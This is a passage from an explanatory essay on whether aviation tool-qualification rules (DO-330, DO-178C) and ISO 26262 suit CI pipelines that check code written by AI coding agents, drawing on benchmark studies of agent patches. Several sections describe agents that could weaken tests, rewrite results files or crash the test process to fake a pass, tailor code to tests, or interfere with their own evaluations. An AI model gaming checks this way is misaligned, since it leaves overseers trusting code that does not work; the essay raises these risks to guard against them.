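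This is a serious weakness in the analogy with two code generators, but it does not mean the agent needs qualification. Human programmers also write code that nobody can predict line by line, and DO-178C deals with it through reviews, analyses and tests. A project can treat the agent's code the same way, but on Pothon's analysis it cannot assume that automated checks will cover everything those reviews covered.

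### Operating conditions, shared errors and protection

The operating conditions of a qualified tool include its configuration and setup. In a CI pipeline, much of this is stored in files alongside the source code. An agent with permission to change those files could lengthen a timeout, exclude a slow test or update a library. The pipeline would then run in an unqualified setup, possibly without any visible sign. Routine updates cause a milder version of the same problem. Pothon explains that when only the operating environment changes, the user can assess the effect without the tool's developer. But if a pipeline's machines update every week, the user would have to repeat even this short assessment regularly.

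FAQ D.7, which Pothon quotes, offers two ways to avoid a common-cause error between a tool and its checker. Separate people can develop the qualified tool in a separate process, although they may work for the same organisation. Alternatively, the qualified tool can use a different technical approach, as when a student solves an equation by one method and checks the answer by another. Pothon adds that the tools cannot share components such as libraries, and that even writing both in the same programming language might defeat the claim that they are dissimilar. MathWorks stresses that it implemented Simulink Code Inspector "completely independently" of Embedded Coder.

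A conventional test runner works nothing like a language model, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason, as long as the agent did not write the runner. If it did, the project would have trouble proving independence. FAQ D.7 warns that demonstrating independence may take more development data than qualification normally needs. A project that relied on independence might therefore have to supply some development data even at TQL-5, which normally treats the tool as a black box.

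An agent and its checker can also become dependent in a subtler way. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an assistant for automotive software with separate tools to generate, edit and verify code. Developers can run the verify tool at any time, and it applies the same rule checks that the agent uses internally. The generated C code scored better than production code that the company's engineers had written. The paper attributes this to what the checkers reward rather than to better code. An agent that keeps revising its code until a set of checks passes will do well on those checks, so a pass becomes weaker evidence about anything they do not measure. Withholding some checks from the agent until the final run would reduce the problem.

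DO-330 defines protection as a mechanism that stops one tool function from adversely affecting another. FAQ C.1 extends the idea to separate tools and gives techniques such as partitioning them in space and time or deactivating functions. Pothon says a project should demonstrate that one tool cannot modify the other's outputs, particularly if both run on the same workstation.

A code generator would damage its checker only by accident. A coding agent runs commands and edits files, often with the goal of making the tests pass, and it could do that by weakening a test or rewriting a results file. The code it writes also runs during the tests, so a faulty or deliberately crafted function could end the test process early and make it report success. A project would need to keep the agent from changing the tests, the pipeline configuration and the stored results, and to run the code under test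 in a separate process from the part of the runner that records verdicts.

DO-330 does little to help confirm that these barriers work. According to Pothon, the objective to confirm protection mechanisms applies at TQL-1 to TQL-4. A pipeline at TQL-5 could therefore meet all 14 of its objectives even if no one had tested whether the agent can tamper with it. The project could close this gap by writing protection into the Tool Operational Requirements.

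### Why checked code earns less credit

A project can claim more credit for testing if it qualifies its code generator than if it checks an unqualified generator's output. Engineers who qualify a generator can run it on a representative set of models and thoroughly test the resulting code. FAQ D.8 allows a project to do this once in place of some tests that it would otherwise repeat for every version of the flight software. AdaCore's *TQL 1 Qualification of a Model Based Code Generator* (2016) also advertises that qualification could automate or remove some analysis of how much code the tests exercise.

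Nobody has done this work for an unqualified generator. Checking its output shows that one piece of code is acceptable but gives no evidence about the next. Pothon concludes that the credit covers only some of the objectives for verifying the output, and that the project may not reduce its testing.

This restriction probably matters less for a coding agent than for a code generator. Companies buy code generators partly to avoid repeated testing, but a CI pipeline reruns the tests on every change anyway, at little extra cost. The expensive part is writing and reviewing tests for new requirements, and using an unqualified agent doesn't justify doing less of it.

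### Where the specialists disagree

The principle that a project may verify an unqualified tool's output is well settled. The effect of using two dissimilar tools, which do the same job but are unlikely to make the same error, is much less clear. DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method of qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017) rejects that description. It explains that using dissimilar tools may change which tools need qualification and at what level, but the project still has to satisfy DO-330 for any tool that needs qualification.

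Pothon's booklet specifies how far the level can fall, which FTP1018 does not, but the booklet gives only his personal view. He reports that the topic was controversial in the Forum, that consensus was difficult to reach, and that the proposal for a paper was withdrawn. He advises applicants to agree on any reduction with the authority early and to explain it in the PSAC, the project's certification plan.

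The most useful reduction in Pothon's analysis is for Criterion 2, where a project at level A or B might qualify two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4. This could help a team that wants to drop some other check but can't get development data from its tool vendor. Pothon argues that using two unqualified tools would earn no credit, because each earns none alone ("n x 0 = 0").

Lawford, in *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, reads the rules more leniently. He describes a toolbox that sends the same question about a table of requirements to two separate provers, PVS and CVC3. Because each prover checks the other, he suggests that neither needs qualification, although the toolbox around them does. He calls the work preliminary. Pothon acknowledges that projects have sometimes been allowed to use two unqualified tools for simple jobs, such as comparing new test results with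 old ones. He doubts that qualifying such widely used tools would reveal many errors.

On either reading, a team that ran its tests in two test runners would still have to qualify a tool. Pothon would require it to qualify at least one of the runners, and Lawford would require it to qualify the program that runs both and compares their results.

Pothon concludes that, overall, the benefits of dissimilar tools "are generally very low". For code generators, he attributes this to the difficulty of building a checker that covers all the objectives. This weighs against trying to build one complete checker for AI-written code, but less strongly against automating a few well-defined checks and leaving the rest to people.

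### Qualifying a small proof checker

NASA's qualification studies explored a way to make the checker smaller and its results stronger. The Rockwell Collins team worked with Kind 2, a model checker that tries to prove that a property holds in every state a system can reach. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (2017), Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated whether a project could leave Kind 2 unqualified and instead qualify a separate program that checks its proofs.

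Qualifying the checker is attractive mainly because it is small. *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015) describes the qualification of Alt-Ergo, an SMT solver that Airbus wanted to use in verifying C code for the A350. SMT solvers decide whether logical formulas about numbers and data can be true. Alt-Ergo had about 10,000 lines of code, and qualifying it took two to three person-months and about 600 tests. The work would have to be repeated for every future version. The major SMT solvers have 100,000 to 250,000 lines, and Tinelli considers the traditional process infeasible for them. LFSC, the proof checker his group uses, has 3,500 lines.

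When Kind 2 finds that a property fails, it can return a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. A bare "yes" offers nothing to check, so Kind 2 can attach a certificate. For a system S and a property P, the certificate is a pair (k, φ), where k is a number and φ is a statement about the system's states. Three things must be true:

1. φ holds in the first k states of every possible run of S.
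2. Whenever φ holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.
3. Wherever φ holds, P holds.

Together, the first two conditions mean that φ holds in every reachable state, and the third means that P does too. With k = 1, this is ordinary mathematical induction. CVC4, a proof-producing SMT solver, proves the conditions, and LFSC checks its proof step by step. A bug in Kind 2 or CVC4 might produce a bad proof, but LFSC should reject it.

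The project needs to show only that Kind 2 gave the right answer in this case, not that it would for every possible system. Kind 2's *Proof Certificates* documentation still describes this arrangement. A project makes the same tradeoff when it checks generated code instead of qualifying the code generator.

Tinelli lists several assumptions that remain even with the smaller checker: the logic is sound, the model and its properties describe the real system accurately, the certificate is sufficient, the checker is correct, and people interpret its input and output properly. A project has to trust the proof rules and the code for their side conditions as well as the checker's 3,500 lines.

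Kind 2 also translates its input into logical formulas before it proves anything, and an error in the translation could lead to a valid proof about the wrong system. Tinelli's group addressed this with dissimilar tools, translating the same input with Kind 2 and with JKind, a comparable Rockwell Collins tool, and then proving that the two translations behaved equivalently.

Checking can also be slow. In Tinelli's preliminary results, most of the small examples took less than a second to check. For the three largest examples, checking the certificate with another solver, Z3, took about two and a half to just over three times as long as the original analysis. The slowest check took almost three hours, which might be acceptable before a formal release, but not for every small change in a busy pipeline.

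Later research has reduced the amount of code that people must take on trust. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes checkers that have been mathematically proved correct. Two of them check results in the annual international competitions for SAT solvers, which are simpler relatives of SMT solvers. NASA's other study, *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report* by Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, looked at ways to reduce risk when several formal tools are chained together, as they would be in a pipeline.

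The same arrangement suits coding agents because an agent can write the proof. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) presents an agent that generates machine-checkable proofs about C code, including Linux kernel modules, without human effort. The agent tries a proof step, reads a proof assistant's response and adjusts. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (2025) describes Marmaragan, a tool for SPARK, which is a programming language designed for formal verification. A language model adds the annotations the proof is missing, and a conventional prover, GNATprove, checks the result. If the model writes a useless annotation, the proof fails and the tool can try again.

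The case for leaving the agent unqualified is probably strongest when the checker verifies proofs. A test runner checks code only on the inputs someone chose, whereas a valid proof covers every input the specification allows. The agent does not need to be reliable, provided that the checker is sound and the agent cannot alter it.

The specification must also come from a source other than the agent, because an agent that wrote both the code and the property to prove could choose a property that was true but trivial. Marmaragan starts from a project that already contains specification files, which avoids the problem if people wrote or reviewed them. A proof that the code computes the right answer would not cover other objectives, such as the limits on execution time and stack usage.

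### A toolchain with AI at almost every stage

*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, takes the idea much further. It proposes a toolchain for cars that follows ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. AI tools would design the software architecture, write the code and test cases, and carry out reviews. Conventional checks, such as static analysis and code coverage, would validate the AI tools' output, with minimal human intervention. Slotosch describes the concept as primarily theoretical and without practical implementation experience, so the paper shows that a specialist in the field takes the approach seriously, but not that it works.

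The weak point of this approach, by the standards of FAQ D.7, would be common-cause error. Suppose a warning is required to sound within two seconds of a fault, and the AI tools misread this as within two seconds of the driver acknowledging the fault. The code and the test would contain the same mistake, and an AI reviewer based on a similar model might well miss it. Static analysis would find no broken rule, and coverage analysis would show that the test had exercised every line.

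## The case that a qualified test tool does not make the tests good enough

A qualified test runner would not have caught the misread warning requirement. It would have correctly recorded a pass, because the code produced the result specified in the test.

The main objection to governing CI pipelines with rules like DO-330's is that a qualified test tool can still run inadequate tests. The Forum for Aeronautical Software describes tool qualification as "merely a check" that a tool does not introduce errors into the product or mask errors already there. A test runner masks an error if it reports a pass when a test fails. If nobody wrote a test that would catch the error, the runner has masked nothing. A project could therefore meet all 14 objectives at TQL-5 and then use its qualified runner for tests that check almost nothing.

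### How much a better test runner can save

Suppose the tests expose a share *d* of the defects in a piece of code, meaning that each of those defects actually makes at least one test fail. If the runner correctly reports a share *r* of those defects, the pipeline catches *d* × *r* of all defects and misses 1 − *d* × *r*. The values below are illustrative.

| Share of defects the tests expose (*d*) | Share of those the runner reports (*r*) | Share that escapes |
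|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.999 | 20.08% |
| 0.80 | 1 | 20.00% |
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 10.09% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 28.00% |

Replacing the runner in the first row with a perfect one would reduce escapes by 0.08 percentage points, whereas improving the tests to expose 90% of defects would roughly halve them.

The last row shows that a bad runner would do damage, so the objection assumes a runner that already works well. That is probably fair for widely used runners under normal conditions. However, *r* is an average, and a runner that silently skipped a folder of tests would miss every defect that only those tests expose.

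### What DO-178C requires of the tests

DO-330 does not need to address the quality of the flight software's tests because DO-178C already does. Under DO-178C, engineers derive tests from the requirements, choosing inputs for both normal and abnormal conditions and working out the expected results. The project then reviews the test cases, checks that the test procedures carry them out accurately, and confirms that the results are correct and any discrepancies are explained. *Transition Final Compliance* (2023), a sample checklist for DO-178C projects, has a separate question for projects that need an independent review of the results.

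Tests that engineers write by reading the source code do not count. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) quotes RTCA's explanation that people naturally take the code's actual output as the expected result. Such tests also cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot, since there is no code to suggest the test. The rule still causes confusion, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software has published a paper on wording that "may seem to authorize structural testing", the term for tests written from code.

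Two kinds of coverage analysis show how thorough the tests are. Requirements coverage analysis confirms that every requirement has tests. Structural coverage analysis shows which parts of the code those tests executed. If some code never ran, the project has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for. Structural coverage analysis measures tests that engineers have already derived from the requirements. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, stresses that it is not a form of testing.

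The required structural coverage depends on the software level. Level D requires none. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision in the code take each possible outcome. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

For example, suppose the code sounds a warning if cabin pressure is low (A) or the pressure sensor has failed (B):

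| Test | A: pressure low | B: sensor failed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | Warning |
| 2 | False | False | No warning |
| 3 | False | True | Warning |

Test 1 alone executes every statement. Tests 1 and 2 together make the decision evaluate to both true and false, which is enough for level B, but both would still pass if the programmer had left out the sensor check. Test 3 would expose that mistake. Only A differs between tests 1 and 2, and only B differs between tests 2 and 3, so the three tests achieve MC/DC.

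A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report data from five level A systems in which two decisions had 36 or more conditions. For 36 independent inputs, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while trying every combination at 100 tests per second would take almost 22 years.

Qualifying a test tool does not help if the requirements are wrong. Holloway points out that DO-178C treats correct software as safe only because a separate safety assessment has already put everything necessary for safety into the requirements.

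DO-178C also calls for independence on many objectives, particularly at levels A and B, which means that someone other than an item's developer, or a tool, has to verify it. Whoever writes the source code from a set of low-level requirements should not also write the test cases for them. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes a maker of level A flight control software where five to ten developers write the code and a separate group of three to five specialists analyses and tests it.

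According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, the standard does not define independence any further, but a position paper by certification authorities does. The rule about persons does not settle whether two sessions of the same AI model could count as two persons. Its purpose suggests they should not, given the risk of a common-cause error.

An ordinary software repository has only some of these safeguards. The last column of the table is a judgment about common practice and does not come from a survey.

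| DO-178C requirement | Software levels | In an ordinary repository |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the high-level requirements | A to D | Rarely, because bug reports and feature requests take the place of requirements |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | A to C | Almost never, because few teams write requirements in such detail |
| Someone checks the test procedures and results | A to C | Partly: reviewers often read new tests, but seldom the results of tests that passed |
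| Tests execute every statement | A to C | Sometimes measured, usually with a target below 100% |
| Every decision takes each outcome | A and B | Occasionally measured |
| MC/DC | A | Almost never |
| Author and verifier are different people | Mainly A and B | Partly: a colleague may review the change, but its author usually writes the tests |

### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

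Using an agent to write both the code and the tests removes most of what independence the repository had. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the loss in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five language models write solutions to tasks from three collections of Python problems, ten solutions per task. They discarded correct solutions and those that failed more than half of the reference tests, then used the hardest remaining fault for each task. Then they asked the models to write tests. A test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

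Tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation, after the faulty code, and about 25% when it wrote them in a fresh conversation from the task description alone. The difference was statistically significant for all five models. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the code.

A model that saw both the description and the code did hardly better than one that saw only the code. This looks like the bias that RTCA's explanation attributes to people, in which expected results come from the code's behaviour instead of the requirement. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected results directly, but they ruled out some other explanations. Working from the description alone did not produce more tests, and those tests often triggered fewer faults but detected more of them. Average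 line coverage was above 95% in both workflows, so a team that looked only at coverage would not have noticed a difference.

The programs were small and the faults were deliberately hard to find, so the rates probably do not apply to a whole repository. Even so, a fresh conversation was a limited remedy, since the tests still missed about three quarters of the faults.

Agents working in real repositories often write tests that check very little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and Sun, 2026) analysed 5,000 recorded runs by six language models. The agents' test files contained substantially more statements that print values than assertions, which make a test fail if a condition is false. A test that only prints values will pass unless the code crashes, and a qualified runner would correctly record that pass. One model, GPT-5.2,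 rarely wrote new test files but solved nearly as many tasks as the top-ranked model. The presence of agent-written tests is therefore weak evidence that the code is right.

### Patches that passed and were still wrong

Tests written by human developers avoid this problem, but they also let wrong code through. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives an agent a reported issue and the code from before a human developer fixed it. The agent's patch, or code change, counts as correct if it passes tests associated with the human fix.

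Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed in the original fix. When the researchers ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. A CI pipeline that runs the full suite would catch these errors.

The researchers then had a language model write tests to find differences between each agent's patch and the human one. These tests revealed differences for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

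In one case, a mathematics library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created a point in a certain mode. The human developer corrected the check, but the agent's patch turned it off in that mode, so the library would accept coordinates that really were imaginary. In 27.3% of the sampled cases, the two patches differed because the agent had changed more behaviour than the human developer. DO-178C's structural coverage analysis helps to expose such unrequested behaviour, but only if the project has requirements to compare it with.

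In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the benchmark much harder. They took 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents and used GPT-5 to write more tests in two stages. In the first, the model wrote tests for patch-related code that no test had executed. In the second, it wrote plausible but wrong patches, then wrote tests to reject any that had passed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.78%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

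Coverage accounted for very little of the improvement. The initial extra tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 tasks. Targeting unexecuted code raised the number to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. A test can execute a faulty line without checking the result that the fault affects.

Stronger tests can also reject good code. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 tasks required details specific to the human fix. They corrected these tests before reporting the main result. Leaving those tasks out would reduce the rejections to 1,683, or about 15%.

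The top agent's figures give a rough estimate of *d*. For every 100 tasks, the original tests rejected about 21 of its patches and the strengthened tests rejected about 17 more. If those 38 patches were the only wrong ones, the original tests exposed about 56% of the wrong patches. With *d* = 0.56, replacing a runner that reports 99.9% of exposed defects with a perfect one would raise the share of wrong patches caught by less than 0.06 of a percentage point.

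Some of the rejected patches also show how much depends on written requirements. In one task, the agent had to change how a database tool passes a password to another program. Twenty-five patches passed the original tests but failed a new one that used a number as the password. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because the human fix converts the password to text, but their summary of the request does not mention numeric passwords. In a DO-178C project, a requirement would have to say which inputs the tool accepts, so reviewers would not need to infer this from someone else's code.

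A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Some tests were so strict that they rejected working code, while others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. Human engineers identified low coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review assisted by AI agents. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

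The most direct comparison between tests and human judgment is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches were for three projects in SWE-bench Verified, and most had passed the automated tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

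The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the automated tests.

Many of the refused patches worked. The maintainers' reasons for refusing patches included poor code quality, departures from the project's standards, damage to other code, and failure to fix the problem. DO-178C assigns questions of style and standards largely to source code reviews. The METR result is therefore better used as an argument for keeping code review than as an estimate of how many defects the tests miss.

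These studies used models released no later than 2025, and METR did not give the models a chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor could. Current agents may well make fewer mistakes. Fewer defects would then reach the tests, but the tests would be no better at detecting them.

### A code author that works toward a pass

The calculation with *d* and *r* assumes that someone properly fixes every defect the pipeline catches. An agent may instead keep changing its code until the tests pass, and each attempt gives a wrong version another chance to pass. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and gets half of them wrong, and the tests expose 80% of the wrong versions. After one attempt, 10 wrong versions have passed. If the agent retries the failed tasks with the same odds until everything passes, the total rises to about 17, even if the test runner works perfectly.

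Human programmers retry too, but an agent can do so hundreds of times at little cost. It could use the failure messages to fix the code properly or to tailor the code to the test. Yu and colleagues suspect that training models to pass tests encourages tailoring. They classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found 47 with faulty logic and 35 with incomplete fixes. These errors fit their explanation, but the study did not compare training methods.

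DO-330 covers tools that fail by accident, not a code author that works toward a false pass. METR reported in August 2026 that investigators had found AI agents interfering with their own evaluations. Protecting the test runner from the agent would address tampering, but faulty code could still pass because the tests are weak.

### Test objectives alongside tool qualification

Supporters of qualification can accept all of this evidence, because aviation has never relied on DO-330 to make tests good. A project that qualifies its runner still has to meet DO-178C's objectives for the tests themselves. A company that adopted DO-330 for its CI pipeline without those objectives would address *r* but not *d*.

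Qualification would still be useful, because evidence about the tests depends on tools. A coverage figure is only as reliable as the analyser that produced it, and Hayhurst and colleagues tell assessors to check whether that analyser needs qualification. A team that evaluates its tests by running them on deliberately wrong code needs a runner that reports the failures correctly.

The tools that read test results can also need correction. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier re-examination of SWE-bench, added tests and improved the benchmark's parser, the program that interprets the test output. It identified 169 patches in SWE-bench Verified, and 176 in a smaller version of the benchmark, that had wrongly counted as passing. The corrections changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard. Qualification should find a parser fault that turns a failure into a pass, and the presence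 of such faults suggests that *r* can fall well below 0.999 in home-made test systems.

A team with a mature runner and weak tests should probably improve the tests first. The easiest step would be to have someone write the tests from the requirement before anyone, human or AI, writes the code. A more ambitious approach is model-based testing. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* reports that one such tool, RT-Tester, derives both the inputs and the expected results from the model. This keeps the code's author from deciding what counts as a pass, as long as a different person or system builds the model.

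Teams could also estimate *d* instead of relying on coverage. *SWE-ABS* in effect does this with mutants, but the method needs a correct solution to start from, which a team building a new feature does not have. The benchmark *SWEPatchTest* (2026) checks whether generated tests can distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones for the same issue. It could help a team choose a test-writing tool, but a good average score would not show that the tests for a particular change were adequate.

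DO-178C's own test objectives come with no such measurements. Holloway notes that the official rationale for statement coverage at level C is only that the committee "deemed" it "satisfactory", and the explanation for level B is similarly brief. Soon after DO-178C appeared, he nevertheless considered the evidence for its predecessor's success quite strong. That evidence comes from software written by people, with detailed requirements and separate test teams, so it is much weaker evidence that the same objectives would work for code written by agents.

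## The case that DO-330 is too heavy, and the lighter rules in other industries

A team with good tests may still decide that qualifying its test tools is too much work. Developers of unmanned aircraft complained that DO-330 could limit their use of helpful tools and restrain innovation. The Forum for Aeronautical Software replied that DO-330 "makes tool qualification look more daunting than it is". The full set of objectives applies only at TQL-1, and most tools are TQL-5, which has 14 objectives. The Forum also argued that tools handle tedious, detailed work better than people, so qualification should not deter applicants from using them.

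This reply addresses the number of objectives but not the work each one requires. A single objective, such as showing that a tool complies with its Tool Operational Requirements (TOR), can take hundreds of tests. The Forum notes that many vendors supply qualification packages, but these are probably rarest for new and free tools, where a restriction would most harm innovation.

### Few measurements of the cost

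Critics of aviation's rules can cite the cost and time that certification takes. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, put the cost of certifying a complex level A system at more than $25 million and the time at typically five or more years. They also give an industry estimate of about $100 per line of code. These figures cover flight software as a whole and do not separate out tool qualification.

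Figures for tools are much smaller and vary widely. Alt-Ergo, the solver that Airbus wanted to use, took two to three person-months to qualify. To compare two ways of working, *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, by Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, assumes that qualifying a tool for car software takes ten working days, but adds that it may take much longer if no vendor kit exists. Most of its authors worked at Validas, which sells qualification kits.

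Research offers little help in choosing between these figures. *Software Tool Qualification* (da Costa and Martins, 2025), a systematic review of 41 studies, found only three that identified pros and cons of the qualification methods they described. So there is very little published evidence on whether TQL-5 is cheap or too expensive for a test tool.

### When the tool or its environment changes

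For a CI pipeline, keeping a tool qualified may cost more than qualifying it initially. A qualification covers one version of a tool, used for a stated purpose in a stated environment. Pothon summarises DO-330's separate rules for three situations. The pipeline examples in the last column are inferences.

| What changes | What the project has to analyse | Example in a CI pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but a new project reuses the tool | Whether the version, data, TOR and environment are all the same, and the required TQL is the same or lower | A second project adopts the same test runner on identical machines |
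| Only the operational environment | Whether the environment in which the developer tested the tool still represents the user's, and how the change affects the user's own verification and validation | The operating system receives a security patch |
| The tool itself | Which verification activities the project needs to repeat | The team installs a new release of the test runner |

Even an unchanged tool needs some work for each new project, because the project's certification plan must state the intention to use it. Pothon reports that DO-330 advises packaging user-dependent data separately from the rest. A company with ten projects could then prepare the common part once.

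CI jobs often start from an image, a stored copy of the operating system, libraries and tools they need. If a team's image updates every week, most updates would change only the environment, but some would include a new release of the test runner.

Library updates are harder to classify. If the runner uses a library to compare decimal numbers, a new version could change which tests pass, even though the runner's own code is the same. DO-330 has objectives for such "external components", but the verification objectives Pothon describes apply only at TQL-1 and TQL-2. A cautious team would treat a library update as a change to the tool if the library can affect whether a test passes.

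If each weekly assessment took, for illustration, half a day, the team would spend 26 working days a year on them. Slotosch and colleagues assume ten days for a whole qualification, so frequent updates could make the assessments take more time than the qualification itself.

The team could automate much of this work by running the tests for the TOR on every new image before adopting it. Da Costa and Martins describe a similar approach for cars, which Wang (not the SWE-bench researcher) and colleagues proposed in 2012. Engineers feed known faults to a verification tool and check that it detects all of them, mainly to reduce the effort of requalifying a modified tool. Under DO-330, someone would still have to analyse what had changed and decide whether the existing tests covered it.

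The team could instead freeze the image and update it once a quarter, which would cut the number of assessments from 52 to four a year. The machines would then go without security patches for up to three months, unless the team made exceptions for urgent ones. The list of known problems in the frozen version would also grow, which would add to the analysis that DO-330 requires.

Dantas and colleagues describe the same conflict for ESBMC, an open-source model checker that researchers have developed since 2009 and extended to nine language front ends. They call the conflict between rapid feature development and DO-330's configuration management "acute", because each release that changes what the tool can do may require requalification.

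They suggest qualifying a stable version with no new features and continuing research on a separate, unqualified branch. They report that AbsInt and AdaCore do this with their commercial tools ASTRÉE and GNAT Pro. They think ESBMC might need a company that can maintain the qualified version for decades. ESBMC's lead developer co-wrote the survey and co-founded a company that the survey names as a candidate. The survey describes a plan, so it does not show how much requalifying ESBMC would cost.

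A test runner is easier to freeze than a research tool because its users rarely need new features, and the unqualified coding agent can keep changing while the runner stays frozen.

### How ISO 26262 classifies tools

Car makers follow ISO 26262, which lets a project avoid qualification if the rest of its process is likely to catch a tool's errors. For each use of a tool, the project rates two things:

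- **Tool impact (TI)** is TI1 if a malfunction could not put an error into the safety-related product or let one go undetected. Otherwise it is TI2.
- **Tool error detection (TD)** measures confidence that the project would prevent or detect a malfunction and the wrong output it produces. As Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* explains, TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers all other cases.

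Together, the two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, whereas TQL-1 in aviation is the most demanding level. For tools at TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four methods of qualification:

- showing that earlier use justifies confidence in the tool;
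- evaluating the process by which its developers built it;
- validating it, usually by testing it against requirements;
- developing it in compliance with a safety standard.

How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the TCL and on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which grades the risk of the car function from A to D (Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*).

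ISO 26262 gives credit for a wider range of safeguards against tool errors than DO-178C does. Under ISO 26262, a project can count restrictions that prevent errors, such as using only some of a tool's functions, as well as checks that detect errors afterwards. DO-178C does exempt a tool from qualification if the project independently verifies its output, so Slotosch and colleagues overstate the difference when they argue that DO-178C ignores the chance of catching a tool's errors elsewhere in the process.

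It can also count a second, independently developed tool that does the same job. Slotosch and colleagues apply this to a chain of a test automation tool, a compiler and the platform that runs the tests. A test would probably fail if the compiler introduced an error into the product code, but a defect could go undetected if the error were in the test program or the automation tool reported the wrong coverage. They suggest repeating the tests at least once before release with a different compiler and coverage tool, after checking that the two sets of tools do not share components.

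Slotosch and colleagues used this method on 37 tools that a company used to develop car software. Under the existing process, 11 tools were rated TCL2 or TCL3. The company added some checks and restrictions, most of which took little effort, such as inspecting a log of the commands sent to the compiler. Ten of the 11 tools then dropped to TCL1, leaving one to qualify.

The evaluation took an average of two days per tool. To estimate the saving, the researchers compared it with a quick classification from the literature, under which 12 of the 25 tools covered needed qualification. Qualifying those 12 at ten days each would take 120 days, while evaluating all 25 in detail and qualifying one would take 60 days.

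The saving depends heavily on the assumed ten days of qualification per tool. If qualification took less than about four and a half days, the detailed evaluation would take more time than it saved. The comparison also leaves out the time people would spend on the added checks in every later release.

### A test runner under ISO 26262

Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car software, has published draft evaluations of several tools in its pipeline. The project's *GoogleTest (GTest) Verification Report* covers version 1.15.0 of GoogleTest, a widely used framework for testing C++ code. The report rates confidence as high or low instead of giving a TCL for each malfunction.

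| Possible malfunction | Affects safety? | Safeguard | Qualification needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to load the input files | Yes | Check the status of the test run | No |
| Fails to write results to a file | Yes | Check the status of the test run | No |
| Fails to collect test results | No | None | No |
| Fails to detect an existing error | Yes | None | Yes |
| Fails to execute a test | No | None | No |
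| Reports an error that does not exist | No | None | No |
| Produces a wrong test report | Yes | Review the report | No |

One malfunction, the false pass, is enough to require qualification. GoogleTest's developers provide no formal requirements, so the testing team has to identify the functions it uses, derive requirements for them from the documentation and validate the tool against those requirements. This is close to what a company would do at TQL-5, so for a test runner whose passes nobody rechecks, the more flexible standard saves much less work than one might expect.

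The table also shows how much depends on the evaluator's judgement. The draft says that failing to run a test has no effect on safety, but a test that silently fails to run cannot expose a defect. The project's draft report on GitHub reaches the opposite conclusion about a very similar malfunction, in which the pipeline reports success even though a test failed or never ran.

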